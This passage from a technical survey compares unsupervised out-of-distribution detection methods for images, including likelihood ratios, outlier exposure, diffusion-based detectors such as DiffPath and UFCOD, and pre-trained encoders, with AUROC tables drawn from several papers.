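| A vs B | Likelihood | Ratio to PNG | Ratio to general Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 |
| CIFAR-10 vs LSUN (scene photographs) | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 0.103 | 0.684 | 0.874 |
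| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.441 | 0.528 |
| CIFAR-100 vs LSUN | 0.663 | 0.775 | 0.810 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-100 | 0.979 | 0.795 | 1.000 |
| SVHN vs LSUN | 0.996 | 0.968 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.613 | 0.730 | 0.857 |

The general Glow improves on likelihood in all nine tests, including those where likelihood already works and PNG makes detection worse. But it barely helps with CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10.

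The bits per dimension suggest why. On CIFAR-10 test images, the general Glow needs 3.41 bits per dimension and the copy trained further on CIFAR-10 needs 3.36. The score therefore depends on a saving of about 150 bits per image, out of more than 10,000. For SVHN, the figures are 2.34 and 2.06, a saving of about 860 bits. Further training on house numbers adds much more to the general model than further training on CIFAR-10's assorted small photographs.

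The two models also need the same architecture. With a PixelCNN as the general model and a Glow as the ID model, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN drops to 0.166. The PixelCNN compresses CIFAR images much better than Glow does but SVHN images only somewhat better, so the score mostly measures the difference between the architectures.

Comparing with plain likelihood overstates the value of the outside images, because there is a better baseline. Glow processes an image in three stages and sets aside part of its noise vector after each one. The last part mostly encodes overall shape, and its contribution to the likelihood alone scores 0.929 against SVHN, 0.600 against CIFAR-100 and 0.828 against LSUN. The general model improves these scores by between 0.01 and 0.07. Even this baseline isn't strictly ID-only, since the ID model started as a copy of the general one.

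Schirrmeister and colleagues also tested on brain scans, with one type of MRI image as the ID data and three other types as OOD. Likelihood scored 0.533, the ratio to the general Glow scored 0.683, and the ratio to a model trained on all four types scored 0.783. The last score shows how well the method can work with a more relevant general model, but that model was trained on the same types of scan that the detector was supposed to flag as OOD.

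### Training against stand-in outliers

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich proposed outlier exposure, which most often trains a labelled classifier. If the classifier gives class k the probability $f_k(x)$ and there are K classes, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}[-\log f_y(x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{outside}}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(x)\Big].$$

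The first term rewards predicting the correct label on ID images. The second term is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the classes, so it penalises confidence on outside images. At test time, a low top probability marks an image as OOD.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the gain with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs, as the outside data. The average AUROC over seven OOD test sets rose from 0.919 for an ordinary classifier to 0.973 with the outside data. On CIFAR-100, the hardest of the seven, it rose only from 0.896 to 0.900.

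Outlier exposure also has a version for generative models, which needs no labels. It uses a margin loss, which penalises the model unless ID images get a log-likelihood higher than that of outside images by a set amount. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced this with a loss built from their ratio. For each outside image x, they add

$$-\lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p_g(x) - \log p_{in}(x)}{T}\right),$$

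where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the general model gives x a much higher likelihood than the ID model does, so training pushes the ID model's likelihood down on outside images. They set T to 1,000, because log-likelihoods of images differ by such large amounts that σ would otherwise almost always be close to 0 or 1.

These are the AUROCs of plain likelihood after each kind of training, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data:

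| OOD data | No outliers | Margin loss | Ratio-based loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.842 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.723 | 0.849 |
| LSUN | 0.693 | 0.820 | 0.949 |

Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a flow can learn to give a dataset low likelihood if it trains on that dataset. Here the flow learned to give house numbers low likelihood from a broad sample of other images, without training on a house-number dataset. After this training, dividing by the general model's likelihood makes little further difference, raising the SVHN score to 0.986 but slightly lowering the other two.

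### Many methods, one density ratio

Bitterwolf and colleagues show that many methods that divide by a general model and many that train against outliers estimate the same quantity, although the two approaches look different.

Suppose a classifier learns to tell ID images from outside images, with λ outside images for every ID image. The best possible classifier gives an image x the probability

$$p(\text{ID} \mid x) = \frac{p_{in}(x)}{p_{in}(x) + \lambda\, p_{out}(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{r(x) + \lambda}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_{in}(x)}{p_{out}(x)}.$$

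The classifier's probability rises with the density ratio r for any value of λ. If r is 4 for one image and 0.25 for another, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 when λ is 1, and about 0.57 and 0.08 when λ is 3. Changing λ never changes the order of the images, so a perfect classifier and a perfect likelihood ratio have the same AUROC on every test.

Plain likelihood fits the same scheme. Uniform random noise has the same density at every image, so ranking images by $p_{in}$ is the same as ranking them by the ratio of $p_{in}$ to the noise density. A perfect likelihood model is therefore equivalent to a perfect classifier between ID images and noise. A real classifier can separate the two almost perfectly by checking whether neighbouring pixels are similar, which doesn't help distinguish a photograph of a horse from one of a house number.

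The background model of Ren and colleagues uses randomly altered ID images as $p_{out}$, and Schirrmeister and colleagues use Tiny Images. Outlier exposure with labels differs a little. Its ideal score is

$$p(\text{ID} \mid x)\left[\max_y p(y \mid x, \text{ID}) - \tfrac{1}{K}\right] + \tfrac{1}{K},$$

which is high only if the image looks in-distribution and also clearly belongs to one class.

If detection depends on the ratio, the choice of outside images should matter more than the method. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested several detectors that had access only to unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. The last row of the table comes from another of their experiments, in which they trained a classifier to separate unlabelled CIFAR-10 from OpenImages. The averages cover the six OOD datasets shown, on which all these detectors were tested.

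| Detector for CIFAR-10 | SVHN | LSUN | CelebA | Smooth noise | CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN likelihood | 0.071 | 0.890 | 0.578 | 0.779 | 0.530 | 0.440 | 0.548 |
| VAE likelihood | 0.210 | 0.830 | 0.481 | 0.917 | 0.513 | 0.551 | 0.584 |
| Likelihood regret | 0.874 | 0.357 | 0.707 | 0.148 | 0.530 | 0.532 | 0.525 |
| Classifier against random noise | 0.712 | 0.347 | 0.351 | 0.471 | 0.473 | 0.412 | 0.461 |
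| Classifier against altered CIFAR-10 images | 0.551 | 0.661 | 0.485 | 0.444 | 0.471 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| Classifier against OpenImages | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.724 | 0.872 |

A simple classifier trained with good outside images scores almost 0.3 higher on average than the best ID-only detector. None of the ID-only detectors is reliable across the six datasets. Likelihood regret, for example, does well on SVHN but ranks smooth noise as more normal than CIFAR-10.

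The equivalence holds only for perfect models. In theory, the PixelCNN and the classifier trained against noise should rank images identically, but on SVHN they score 0.071 and 0.712. Different groups keep finding values close to 0.07 with different models, so the PixelCNN's score can't be due to random fluctuation, which is how Bitterwolf and colleagues explain such differences. The theory leaves out the effect of the architecture.

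Still, the classifier is a hard baseline for more elaborate methods to beat. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained one to separate CIFAR-10 from Tiny Images without using CIFAR-10's class labels. It scored 0.93 on SVHN, 0.89 on CIFAR-100 and 0.93 on LSUN. Their best unsupervised Glow detector scored lower on CIFAR-100, at 0.868.

### When the outside images resemble the test

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images. A random million images from that collection would include roughly 750 from each subset. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images before training, and Schirrmeister and colleagues found that removing them did not substantially change their models' bits per dimension.

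Removing duplicates doesn't solve the main problem. In CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, the remaining stand-in outliers still come from the same collection as the test outliers, and they presumably show many of the same kinds of object.

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained detectors for CIFAR-10 with three different sets of outside images. These detectors share a network with a labelled classifier, so they aren't unsupervised, but they show how much the outside images matter:

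| Outside images | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.683 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.948 |
| SVHN | 1.000 | 0.651 | 0.552 |

Tiny Images and OpenImages are about equally good for detecting house numbers and faces. On CIFAR-100, Tiny Images are better by 0.265.

Overlap in content may not explain all of that difference. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that if the outside images were resized by a different method from the ID images, the classifier would separate the two groups perfectly in training and learn nothing useful about other datasets. Shrinking OpenImages photographs to 32×32 may leave traces that allow this, whereas Tiny Images and CIFAR already share a format. The OpenImages detectors also trained with stronger image distortions. Whatever the causes, 0.948 is a poor guide to how the detector would do on near-OOD images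 from another source.

The SVHN row is the extreme case. A detector that trains on house numbers as its outliers recognises house numbers perfectly and little else.

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images have since withdrawn it after other researchers pointed out that it contained offensive images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no replacement that works as well for the CIFAR datasets.

### DiffPath

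The methods so far still train something on each new ID dataset. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, asked whether one diffusion model could serve for all of them. Their detector, DiffPath, works like this:

1. Turn the image into noise in ten deterministic steps. At each step t the network outputs $\epsilon_t$, its estimate of the noise in the image, which also determines the direction and speed of the path.
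2. Approximate how fast that output changes, $\partial_t \epsilon_t \approx (\epsilon_{t+\Delta t} - \epsilon_t)/\Delta t$. This serves as a measure of the path's curvature.
3. Compute six sums over all steps t and all pixel values i, namely $\sum_{t,i} \epsilon_{t,i}^{\,p}$ and $\sum_{t,i} (\partial_t \epsilon_{t,i})^p$ for p = 1, 2 and 3.
4. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to the six sums for the ID training images, and flag a test image if its sums have low density under the mixture.

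The six sums include odd powers because squaring removes the sign. A photographic negative follows a mirror image of the original's path, so a simpler version of DiffPath that uses only squared curvature scores exactly 0.500 at telling CIFAR-10 images from their negatives, while the six sums score 0.994.

The ID data come in only at step 4. Heng and colleagues motivate the method with a theorem that relates the KL divergence between two datasets to the difference between their noise predictions. But the theorem assumes a separate, perfect model for each dataset. Heng and colleagues observed in experiments that one model, trained on neither dataset, can replace both models.

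They tested DiffPath on twelve pairs, with CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA as the ID datasets and CIFAR-100 and Textures as additional OOD data. They also varied the diffusion model's training data. The two middle averages below are calculated separately for pairs with and without CelebA.

| Diffusion model trained on | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | Six pairs without CelebA | Six pairs with CelebA | All twelve |
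|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.910 | 0.897 | 0.883 | 0.979 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.939 | 0.484 | 0.888 | 0.818 | 0.853 |
| ImageNet | 0.856 | 0.502 | 0.857 | 0.844 | 0.850 |
| SVHN | 0.742 | 0.482 | 0.861 | 0.814 | 0.838 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.338 | 0.426 | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.501 |

The CelebA model leads the ImageNet model by 0.081 overall, but only by 0.026 on the pairs without CelebA. About five-sixths of the lead comes from pairs in which the model had trained on images from one of the two datasets.

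In four of the six pairs with CelebA, the faces are the ID data, so any ordinary detector would train on them. Training on faces is a problem in the other two pairs, where they are the outliers. On CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, the model that has trained on faces scores 0.897, while every other model scores at chance or slightly below. Heng and colleagues acknowledge that the model benefits from exposure to CelebA, but they describe this as exposure to the ID data, and in this pair the ID data is CIFAR-10.

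Training on the outliers doesn't always help, however. The SVHN model is the worst of the four trained models at CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. So what a diffusion model learns from a dataset seems to matter more than whether that dataset contains the outliers, and a model may learn something useful from faces that it doesn't learn from house numbers.

Heng and colleagues' ablation allows a comparison, which they don't draw out, between DiffPath models trained on ID images and those trained on outside images. When every test uses the model trained on its own ID dataset, the twelve AUROCs average 0.905. The ImageNet model, which was trained on none of the test datasets, averages 0.055 lower. The CelebA model averages 0.026 higher, but slightly lower if CIFAR-10 vs CelebA is excluded (0.934 against 0.943). The ImageNet model works at 64×64 pixels and the others at 32×32, so resolution may also affect that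 comparison. These results don't suggest that outside images make DiffPath more accurate, except where those images include the outliers.

### Later single-model detectors

Two newer detectors also use a diffusion model trained on CelebA and also include CelebA among their test datasets.

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, start from the same trained model as DiffPath but don't follow a whole path. Let $s(x) = -\nabla \log p(x)$ be the slope of the negative log-density, which a diffusion model estimates directly. Their statistic is

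$$T(x) = \frac{\|s(x)\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\nabla s(x))}.$$

The denominator measures how sharply the log-density curves around x. The numerator and denominator have the same average over samples from p, so typical samples should have a T close to 1. For example, T is $\|x\|^2/(d\sigma^2)$ for a d-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ. When d is large, T is close to 1 for nearly all samples, but it is 0 at the centre, where the density is highest. The detector computes T at two noise levels and flags an image if either value is unusual compared with those of the ID images.

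Barkley and colleagues report that this takes about as much compute as four runs of the network, compared with ten for DiffPath, and that the runs can happen in parallel. They chose the noise levels using only ID data, and they criticise DiffPath for tuning its settings on OOD benchmarks. Their results show that tuning SCOPED in this way, by picking the single best noise level for each test after the fact, would raise its average from 0.89 to 0.94 and its score on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 from 0.477 to 0.768.

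The second detector is UFCOD, from Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry over Density*. It adds ten different amounts of noise to an image and keeps only two numbers, the sum of the squared noise predictions and the sum of their squared changes from one level to the next. The score is a smoothed distance from the nearest of about 100 ID reference images:

$$S(x) = -T\log \sum_{i=1}^{m} \exp\!\left(-\|f(x) - f_i\|/T\right),$$

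where f(x) holds the two numbers for the test image, $f_i$ those for reference image i, and T is a constant, here 0.5.

SCOPED's tests don't include Textures, so the table below averages each detector's results over the nine pairs common to all the papers, and then over the four that don't include CelebA.

| Detector | Backbone trained on | Nine pairs | Four pairs without CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
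| DiffPath | Each test's own ID data | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| DiffPath | ImageNet | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| DiffPath | CelebA | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| SCOPED | CelebA | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| UFCOD | CelebA | 0.93 | 0.86 |

All three CelebA-trained detectors look weaker when the pairs with CelebA are excluded, and none of them matches DiffPath with a separate model for each ID dataset. UFCOD also loses its lead over DiffPath. It averages 0.937 against DiffPath's 0.931 over all twelve pairs, but both average 0.883 on the six without CelebA.

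Shawn Li and colleagues claim that UFCOD matches or beats methods trained on 50,000 or more images. Their main table doesn't support this, because the baselines they retrained were trained only on CIFAR-10, even in the tests where SVHN or CelebA is the ID data. Some of their figures also conflict, with UFCOD scoring 0.951 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN in the main table but 0.881 in the discussion of the results.

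Their explanation of why it works, that the noise predictions are larger for images unlike the model's training data, is also doubtful. The model was trained on CelebA, yet in their own measurements CelebA has the largest average prediction of the three ID datasets (5.62, against 4.21 for CIFAR-10 and 3.87 for SVHN). The detector can still work as long as the ID images cluster somewhere the OOD images don't.

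### The case for a shared model

The best argument for a shared backbone is convenience, because a conventional detector needs a new model whenever the ID data change. Schirrmeister and colleagues report that their Glow experiments each took two to eight days on a single graphics card. With DiffPath, a new ID dataset only requires running its images through an existing network and fitting a small mixture model to six numbers per image.

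A shared model also allows detection when there are too few ID images to train a generative model. With 100 reference images, UFCOD reaches 97% of the performance it has with the full ID dataset. Shawn Li and colleagues chose these images to represent the ID data well, which presumably requires a larger pool to choose from, but choosing them at random lowered the average AUROC by only 0.01.

Someone with many small or changing datasets may be better served by an existing model that averages 0.85 than by training a dozen models to average 0.90. Schirrmeister and colleagues' ratio also avoids some of this training, because one general model can serve every ID dataset of ordinary photographs, though each dataset still needs its own ID model.

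It is less clear how to choose the shared model's training data. ImageNet is far more varied than CelebA but gives lower scores even on the pairs without faces. Similarly, when Barkley and colleagues trained detectors on recordings of simulated robots, the most varied recordings gave consistently weaker detectors for two of the three robots. Heng and colleagues warn that models of natural images may not suit specialised data such as medical scans, and suggest including images from the relevant field in training. A hospital could do that, but the more closely the training images match its own scans, the less it can rely on a general model that somebody else has already trained.

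## What advantage does a pre-trained encoder give?

A pre-trained encoder is a network, already trained on other data, that turns an image into a feature vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Two photographs of horses can differ in almost every pixel and still have similar feature vectors. Encoders help most on near-OOD tests such as CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, where models trained only on the ID data are weakest. Some detectors use an encoder openly, but it is easy to miss in others, including two diffusion detectors that their designers call unsupervised.

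### Encoders inside reconstruction detectors

Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) introduced DDPM-OOD in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*. It adds 100 different amounts of noise to a test image and restores each noisy copy with a diffusion model trained on the ID data. It then compares every restoration with the original in two ways. One is the mean squared error between pixels, and the other is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which works like this:

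1. Run both images through a trained network, here the image classifier AlexNet, and keep the outputs of several layers.
2. At each position in each layer, scale the vector of outputs to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's vector from the other's, multiply each entry by a fixed weight, and add up the squares.
4. Average over the positions and add up the layers.

As a formula, with $a^l_{hw}$ and $\hat a^l_{hw}$ for the scaled vectors of the two images in layer l, $w_l$ for the weights and $H_l \times W_l$ for the size of the layer,

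$$d(x,\hat x)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\| w_l\odot(a^l_{hw}-\hat a^l_{hw})\big\|_2^2 .$$

AlexNet learned its features from more than a million labelled ImageNet photographs, and LPIPS uses weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike. Graham and colleagues define unsupervised models as those that need only ID data for training. Their diffusion model meets this definition, but AlexNet does not.

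Their ablation shows how much LPIPS contributes. These are the results for the seven tests that use two different datasets, with averages added:

| A vs B | Pixel error | LPIPS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST vs MNIST | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.863 | 0.983 | 0.990 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.775 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
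| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.923 | 0.990 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.805 | 0.889 | 0.945 |

On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the encoder turns a detector that does worse than guessing into a nearly perfect one. (Other papers report quite different scores for DDPM-OOD on this pair.) LPIPS also does well on SVHN vs CIFAR-10, so it isn't just reversing the order of the scores. But it is no better than guessing on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, where pixel error works moderately well.

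The encoder also affects the paper's main comparison. The strongest competing method is density-of-states estimation, which uses only the ID data. DDPM-OOD beats it on five of these seven tests, but would beat it on only two with pixel error alone. The remaining eight tests use flipped copies of the ID images as OOD data, and DDPM-OOD beats it on all of them with or without LPIPS. So the diffusion model has some merit without the encoder, but not on the dataset pair for which such detectors are best known.

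LMD, a similar detector, also depends on LPIPS. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*. They divide an image into an 8×8 checkerboard, hide half of the squares, and let a diffusion model trained on the ID data fill them in. They do this ten times, swapping the hidden and visible squares each time, and use the median LPIPS distance from the original as the score. They also tried other distances:

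| Distance | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | KMNIST vs MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | 0.155 | 0.548 | 0.835 |
| SSIM (local brightness, contrast and structure) | 0.329 | 0.624 | 0.922 |
| LPIPS | 0.992 | 0.607 | 0.978 |
| Features from SimCLRv2 | 0.970 | 0.713 | 0.920 |

KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and SimCLRv2 is an encoder trained on ImageNet without labels. The 0.155 for pixel error is close to the 0.148 that Javid and colleagues got from the reconstruction error of a different diffusion model. Both distances that use a pre-trained network exceed 0.95 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, while the two that don't are well below 0.5.

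Liu and colleagues observe that noise almost overwhelms the filled-in house numbers. Yet these images have smaller pixel errors than CIFAR-10 photographs, which are harder to fill in. LPIPS may avoid this problem partly because it scales its vectors to a fixed length, so a faint error in a smooth area can still count heavily.

Liu and colleagues also tested an encoder without a generative model, in a detector that applies a simple distance to SimCLRv2 features. Over the six ordered pairs of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, this detector averages 0.835 and LMD 0.824. Over six pairs of greyscale datasets, it averages 0.806 and LMD 0.989. The diffusion model therefore adds a great deal for digits, characters and clothing, but nothing on average for the colour images.

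A detector can also succeed on the usual pairs without an encoder. Kamkari and colleagues ran the reconstruction method and their own detector, which uses no encoder, on the same diffusion models. Both average 0.931 over eight tests, although their detector has the advantage of the best pair of thresholds.

A latent diffusion model uses an encoder at a different point. The encoder compresses each image into a smaller code, and the model learns to remove noise from these codes instead of from pixels. *Unsupervised 3D out-of-distribution detection with latent diffusion models* (2023) applies the DDPM-OOD method to such a model, again with both pixel error and perceptual similarity. An encoder trained only on ID images adds no outside information directly, but the ready-made encoder of a public image generator does, because it was trained on a large outside collection.

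Kamkari and colleagues write that Graham and colleagues used latent diffusion models, which make OOD detection easier. This seems to be a misunderstanding. Graham and colleagues took their network design from the work on latent diffusion, but they describe adding noise to the image itself and don't mention an encoder that compresses it.

### Detectors that work on features

Using an encoder openly is simpler. The designer runs every ID training image through the fixed encoder and fits a detector to the resulting feature vectors. Three kinds of score are common. In each formula, z is the test image's feature vector, and a higher score means a more anomalous image.

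The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the k-th closest ID training vector, after scaling all vectors to length 1:

$$S(x) = \|z - z_{(k)}\|_2 .$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far z is from the average ID vector μ, taking account of how much the ID features vary in each direction:

$$S(x) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu),$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the ID features. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10, another has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. An image that is 5 units from the average in the first feature scores 0.25, and one that is 5 units away in the second scores 25. This distance ranks images exactly as the likelihood of a single Gaussian would, so it is the feature-space version of the Gaussian that Just and Ghosal fitted to pixels. Older versions use a separate average for each class and therefore need labels.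 A label-free alternative finds clusters in the features and uses the distance to the nearest cluster centre.

The third score is the negative log-likelihood from a generative model of the features. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) use a small diffusion model for this in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. The model carries the vector z(0) step by step to a noise vector z(1), and the log-likelihood is

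$$\log p_0(z(0)) = \log p_1(z(1)) + \int_0^1 \nabla\cdot f_\theta(z(t),t)\,dt .$$

Here $f_\theta$ gives the direction and speed of the movement, and the integral corrects for how the movement stretches or squeezes the space, much as a flow does. Training takes about 12 minutes on one graphics card, because a vector of 768 numbers is far easier to model than an image.

### Does the encoder need outside images?

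Soon after researchers discovered the likelihood failures, Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) proposed fitting flows to image embeddings (feature vectors) instead of pixels. According to *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022), the purpose was to make the flow learn what the images depict rather than local pixel patterns.

Other researchers trained a new encoder on each ID dataset, without labels. Most used contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to copies of different images. This could take more than a thousand passes through the data. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2021) asked in *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data for Outlier Detection?* whether a single ImageNet encoder could replace all of these. They used SimCLRv2 with the cluster version of the Mahalanobis distance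 and compared it with several alternatives. These are some of the results with CIFAR-10 as the ID data:

| OOD data | ImageNet encoder, trained with labels | ImageNet encoder, trained without labels | CSI, trained on CIFAR-10 without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.863 | 0.983 | 0.998 |
| LSUN | 0.699 | 0.929 | 0.903 |
| ImageNet | 0.768 | 0.918 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.704 | 0.817 | 0.892 |

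CSI, a contrastive method that trains on the ID data, beats the SimCLRv2 detector on three of the four tests, including the one whose OOD images come from ImageNet, which SimCLRv2 was trained on. So a good encoder can be trained without outside images, at least when there are 50,000 ID images to learn from. The main advantage of the ImageNet encoder is that it avoids the need to train a new one.

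However, CSI does make assumptions about OOD data. During training it treats certain strongly altered copies of the ID images as different images, and its designers had to choose those alterations. These copies serve as a mild stand-in for outliers.

Training without labels clearly suits detection better here. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a classifier mainly keeps the information that separates ImageNet's own classes, which may be useless for other data. Image preparation can also easily influence a score. The table uses cleanly resized versions of the LSUN and ImageNet images. On the older versions, which contain artificial noise from faulty resizing, the SimCLRv2 detector scores 0.985 and 0.986, about 0.06 higher.

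### Encoder or detection method?

Ding and colleagues varied the encoder and the detection method separately. Besides nearest neighbours and their diffusion model, they used the residual score, which measures how much of a feature vector lies in the directions in which ID features vary least. All three encoders in their main comparison learned without labels, and the ID data was ImageNet. These are averages over four OOD datasets:

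| Encoder | Nearest neighbours | Residual | Diffusion likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.666 | 0.655 | 0.638 |
| DINO | 0.873 | 0.900 | 0.872 |
| DINOv2 | 0.931 | 0.922 | 0.932 |

Changing the encoder can shift the average by more than 0.26, compared with less than 0.03 for changing the method. A comparison of diffusion likelihood on DINOv2 features with nearest neighbours on MAE features would therefore make the diffusion model look much better, even though almost all of the improvement comes from the encoder.

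The encoder's training method seems to matter more than its training data. MAE and DINO have the same architecture and were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, but MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of an image pixel by pixel, while DINO learns to give consistent outputs for different views of an image. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) say in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* that MAE's method leaves more low-level information in its features. The difference in training method changes the score by more than 0.2 with every detection method.

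Those photographs are also the ID data in this test, so DINO adds no outside information, and its scores of 0.87 to 0.90 would count as fully unsupervised even in the strict sense. DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images, scores 0.02 to 0.06 higher, but some of that gain may come from its improved training method.

The second experiment used microscope images of tissue, with healthy tissue as the ID data and tumours as the OOD data:

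| Encoder | Nearest neighbours | Residual | Diffusion likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO (ordinary photographs) | 0.608 | 0.611 | 0.613 |
| Pathology-SSL (tissue images) | 0.853 | 0.758 | 0.815 |
| Uni (tissue images) | 0.884 | 0.891 | 0.894 |

The training data matters here, because an encoder that works well on photographs is of little use for tumours, whatever the detection method. The choice of detection method can also matter, since the three methods differ by almost 0.1 with Pathology-SSL features. Ding and colleagues found that the residual score depends on how many directions it uses, and that the best number for Pathology-SSL was unusual.

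Their results with classifiers as encoders are also less favourable to their own method. With the features of one vision transformer (ViT), the diffusion likelihood averages 0.952 and nearest neighbours 0.925. With all five other classifiers, the diffusion likelihood scores lowest of the label-free methods, up to 0.065 below nearest neighbours.

The effects of the encoder and the detection method were also closer in size in the ablation by Xiao and colleagues. They took one group of CIFAR-100 classes at a time as the ID data and treated the others as OOD. Changing the encoder moved the average AUROC between 0.871 and 0.940, and changing the detection method moved it between 0.867 and 0.926. How they enlarged the small images to fit the encoder mattered more than either, with averages from 0.807 to 0.928. The choice of encoder matters most when some candidates are poor, as in the comparison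 with MAE, but not necessarily when all are reasonable.

Larger encoders seem to narrow the differences between methods. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested this in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They used three sizes of the encoder DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, to compare the plain Mahalanobis distance with ReSCOPED, a version of SCOPED that runs on feature vectors.

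| A vs B | Mahalanobis: small | base | large | ReSCOPED: small | base | large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.968 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 | 0.864 | 0.919 | 0.969 |
| ImageNet-200 vs SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 | 0.617 | 0.829 | 0.855 |
| ImageNet-200 vs NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 | 0.612 | 0.838 | 0.910 |

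ImageNet-200 contains 200 of ImageNet's classes, and SSB-hard and NINCO are near-OOD sets of other objects. On these two harder tests, the average gap between the methods shrinks from 0.093 with the small encoder to 0.005 with the large one. But the larger encoders do slightly worse on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN.

The gain over models trained only on the ID data is largest on near-OOD tests. For CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, ReSCOPED with the large encoder reaches 0.943, while DUO, the best detector in Javid and colleagues' comparison, reaches 0.657. The resizing problem is unlikely to explain this, because both datasets have the same format and Barkley and colleagues shrank images from every small-image dataset to 32×32 before enlarging them. But the gain provides almost no evidence for ReSCOPED's detection method, since a Gaussian fitted to the same features does just as well on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100.

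Language models show a similar but less regular pattern. On CLINC150, a set of requests to a virtual assistant, the Mahalanobis distance scores 0.791 with features from the older model BERT and 0.903 with features from Qwen3-4B. On a second benchmark, with film reviews as the ID texts and texts from other sources as the OOD texts, BERT does slightly better than Qwen3-4B (0.965 against 0.951).

### What features leave out

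Even a very good encoder may discard what distinguishes the OOD images. Yucen Lily Li and colleagues estimated this loss by training a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, which no real detector could do. With ImageNet as the ID data and other kinds of object as the OOD data, the classifier had an AUROC below 0.95 on features from the largest DINOv2 model. They call the shortfall irreducible for any method based on those features. That is a little too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might do better, but real detectors did worse than even the linear one.

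Much of the remaining gap comes from irrelevant features. Keeping only the directions most useful for a particular OOD dataset improved the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average across four ImageNet classifiers. But the directions useful for one OOD dataset made detection of others worse, so choosing them requires knowing what the outliers will be.

They also question whether a better density model of features gives better detection. When they made a Gaussian model of ResNet-50 features fit the ID data steadily worse, detection improved. Ding and colleagues found the opposite with diffusion models of DINOv2 features, where the better-fitting models detected more. The two studies used different encoders and different density models, so it isn't clear which difference causes the disagreement. Either way, using features instead of pixels doesn't guarantee that likelihood is a reliable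 score.

### Leakage from pre-training

The main objection to pre-trained encoders is that the test data may not be unfamiliar to them. ImageNet-O, one of the OOD datasets that Ding and colleagues use, consists of photographs from ImageNet-21K whose categories are not among the 1,000 ID classes. Their best classifier encoder, the ViT, learned from ImageNet-21K with labels, so its training taught it to recognise the categories that the test treats as unknown.

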